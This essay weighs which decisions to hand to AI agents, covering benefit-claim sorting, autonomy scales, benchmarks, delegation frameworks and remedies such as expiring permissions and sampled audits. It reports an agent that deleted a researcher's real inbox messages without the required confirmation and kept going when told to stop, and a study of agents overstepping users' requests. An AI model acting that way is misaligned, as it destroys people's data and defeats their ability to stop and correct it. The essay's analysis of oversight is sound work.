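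Calculating a benefit payment is safe to hand to a machine, even though a family may depend on the money for rent. Once the family and the benefits office agree on the family's income, rent and number of children, published rates determine the amount. The family can check the calculation, and the office can quickly make up any shortfall.

Sorting the claims is riskier, although it sounds more like paperwork. Suppose software sends 1,000 of 10,000 claims to investigators, who take six weeks, and 800 of those claims are honest. Those 800 families go six weeks without money, even though nobody has refused their claims. The office could let the software approve claims by itself and have a member of staff confirm every delay or refusal. The software's unsupervised mistakes would then mostly cost the state money, unless the office later demanded it back from the families.

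### When the answers conflict

Decisions about messages and news are hard to sort because one bad choice does little harm, which favors handing them over, but each choice can affect a person's later options, which favors keeping them. The later options should usually count for more, because they include the chance to notice a mistake and correct it. This holds only where the person cares about those options. A software agent that buys one brand of soap becomes more likely to buy it again, but someone who doesn't care about the brand has no reason to choose it herself.

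Using one system for everybody can be a reason for or against a handover. A single program may treat similar benefit claims more equally than fifty clerks would, but it can repeat one mistake thousands of times. If outsiders can see the program's criteria and challenge its results, it may well be better than the clerks, but otherwise the clerks are safer.

Making a decision yourself to practise a skill can lead to a worse result. Ruth may reasonably send a clumsier reply than her agent would have written, because she wants to stay good at dealing with people. A benefits officer can't justify a worse decision that way, because the family it affects never agreed to accept one for the sake of her practice. When a choice binds others, their interest in a good result should come before the decision-maker's interest in learning.

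Someone with time for only one question should usually ask whether she would see the results and could take the task back, because she could then correct a wrong answer to any of the other questions. The exception is harm that comes too fast to stop. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her real inbox without confirming and did not stop when she told it to. For deletions, large payments and evictions, the first question should be how much could be lost.

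### Published schemes

*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) introduces the *Human Agency Scale*, a five-level scheme for dividing decisions between people and AI. At H1 an AI agent does the whole task alone, at H3 it is an equal partner, and at H5 it cannot function without continuous human involvement. The study covered 844 tasks from 104 occupations. It surveyed 1,500 American workers about tasks in their own jobs, and 52 AI experts rated the same tasks.

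Workers favoured automating 46.1% of the tasks, most often to free time for more valuable work. In 47 of the 104 occupations, they most often wanted an equal partnership with AI agents. On 47.5% of tasks, they wanted more human involvement than the experts thought necessary. The data are from early 2025, and the experts would probably say today's agents need less help.

The scale measures something narrower than its name suggests, because Shao and colleagues asked how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively". Software that needs no help to set the order of a council's agenda would be rated H1, however much power that gave it. Wheeler and colleagues asked people a similar question about everyday tasks. After they adjusted for other factors, the answers did not predict how much of a task people wanted to hand over, but how far people wanted the AI to take the lead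 did. Needing help with a task therefore seems to be different from wanting authority over it.

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) scored 25 AI assistant models on six behaviours, using 500 simulated requests for each. One behaviour is leaving important decisions to the user. In those tests, a simulated user asks the model to make a major life decision, gives a reason such as stress, and says she will act on the answer. The models averaged 39.2% on this behaviour, with Anthropic's at 59.5% and xAI's at 17.8%. Typically, a model expressed hesitation but still recommended a course of action.

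An AI model did the scoring. It agreed with the average of human raters better than individual raters agreed with the average of the others, partly because people disagree so much about what supports someone's agency. Sunstein would point out that a user who asks for a decision may also have good reasons for not wanting to make it herself. The models tested are old, so their scores are weak evidence about current products. The more lasting problem is that each test consists of one request, so an assistant could score 100% for leaving important decisions to its users while making thousands of small ones for them. Sturgeon and colleagues call for tests that run over many sessions, and warn developers not to treat the scores as targets.

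Google DeepMind's proposal comes closest to the seven questions. Tomašev and colleagues classify tasks by eleven traits, including how much depends on the result, whether anyone can reverse or verify it, and how far success is a matter of taste. Agents would have standing permission for routine, reversible tasks. For risky tasks, they would get permission for one task at a time, sometimes after a person had approved it. Tomašev and colleagues also warn against relying on too few underlying models. They report no experiment, so nobody yet knows how well the scheme would work.

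Two parts of the proposal suit personal choices badly. The first is a "complexity floor" that lets short, predictable and unimportant tasks skip the safeguards, which would probably exempt each of Ruth's replies. The second is to keep dividing any task that is too subjective to verify until each part is verifiable. Ruth could check a reply's date, spelling and politeness separately and still not know whether she should have gone to the lunch.

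*HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI, would treat the replies more strictly. It gives AI only the lowest tier of autonomy when a result is hard to verify, even if a mistake would do little harm. An AI system has to earn more autonomy on each type of task through its record at lower tiers. This approach suits Ruth's messages better, though she would have to judge the record by more than politeness.

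*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) deals with authority directly, distinguishing what an agent can do from what an organisation allows it to do. At the highest of its five levels, people set policies in advance and agents make decisions within them. Many software developers would give AI much less authority. *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026) analysed 1,535 responses from 448 developers, and in 74% of the responses, developers would let AI do no more than produce work, with people keeping the decisions.

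*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) distinguishes doing AI research from authorising steps where a mistake would be severe or hard to reverse, such as deploying a model or weakening the oversight of agents. It also warns that companies may soon let agents choose which research questions to investigate. A manager who kept every final approval could then still lose control over what came up for approval, as the councillors could.

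### Making a handover safer

People can often reduce the risks of a handover without taking the task back. One way is to give the handover an expiry date. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes digital credentials that let an agent act for a fixed period, unless the owner revokes them sooner.

Subscriptions provide some evidence that this would help. In *Selling Subscriptions*, Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025) studied ten American services whose customers usually had to renew actively when their payment card was replaced. Cancellations jumped at all ten in the months when cards were replaced. In one of the researchers' models, subscribers made a real decision about renewing in only 18% of ordinary months on average. The researchers estimate that requiring a choice every six months would cut the extra revenue sellers earn from inattention by 45%, assuming the same people signed up.

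An expiry date may also make people more willing to try an agent. Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain (2026), in *Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia*, offered more than a million readers of a European newspaper a subscription that either renewed or ended automatically. Automatic renewal reduced take-up by 35%, which suggests that many readers expected to forget to cancel.

A handover can lapse at a bad moment, such as just before an agent was due to order a repeat prescription. Renewing with a single tap could also become automatic, whereas people with a new card had to enter its details. A renewal notice would be more useful if it listed what the agent had declined or hidden since the last one.

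Another remedy is to review a random sample of an agent's decisions, because people who have to approve every action stop looking. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents handling files, and in 80 of them users had let the agent act without asking. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Perplexity and Anthropic regard this approval fatigue as a core vulnerability.

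*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a scheme for software security. At one level, the machine acts alone within a range of reversible actions with limited consequences, while a person can stop it at any time and audits a sample afterwards. If an agent misjudges 3% of its replies and Ruth reads 20 at random, she has a 46% chance of finding at least one bad reply (1 − 0.97²⁰). Reading 100 raises that to 95%. But if the agent makes a disastrous mistake once in 1,000 replies, reading 100 gives her less than a 10% chance of seeing it. Sampling therefore suits frequent small errors, but rare disasters need a firm limit. Her sample also has to include messages the agent hid.

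The best evidence on stating standards in advance is discouraging. Yan had 113 people without a professional software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some approved each action, some relied on a model to review actions, and some first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. Those who set rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the overreach than those who approved each action, and 14.5 points less than those who relied on a model.

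The rules mostly failed because they settled so little. People chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and they had personally approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead. The rules reduced prompts from 18 to about 11, but setting them up took time, so people did not reliably save time overall. Few people set firm rules, so Yan's experiment does not show that such rules are useless. A rule such as "never delete" settles the matter in advance, provided that software outside the agent enforces it, but it will also block the one deletion the user wanted.

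Competition between providers helps only if people try the alternatives. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) ran a field experiment on why so many people use Google. Making Google users choose between search engines raised Bing's share by only 1.1 percentage points, according to the paper's summary. But when the researchers paid people to use Bing for two weeks, 33% preferred to stay with it. The researchers also changed some users' default to Bing, and many of them never switched back, apparently through inattention.

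Ruth would therefore learn more from using a rival agent for two weeks than from knowing that she could, though she would have to explain her preferences again and give a second company access to her messages. A council could run a rival program on fifty letters and have a clerk read those that the two programs filed differently. Where the programs agreed, both could still be wrong, because models often make the same mistakes.

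The last remedy is for people to keep making some choices themselves, as practice. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that people who oversee agents regularly do the underlying task without AI, and that organisations rotate them between assisted and unassisted work. Tomašev and colleagues likewise suggest giving people some tasks that an agent would otherwise do, so that they can still judge its results. Neither work tests whether this preserves skill. The studies of pilots and students make that plausible, but they do not show how much practice is enough.

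Practice takes time, and practising on decisions that affect other people could harm them. A benefits office could avoid most of the harm by having staff decide one claim in twenty before they see the software's answer, and sending any disagreement to a second officer. If the office handles 400 claims a month and staff spend half an hour on each one they decide, this would take ten hours a month, plus the time spent on disagreements. The office would also learn how often staff and the software disagree.
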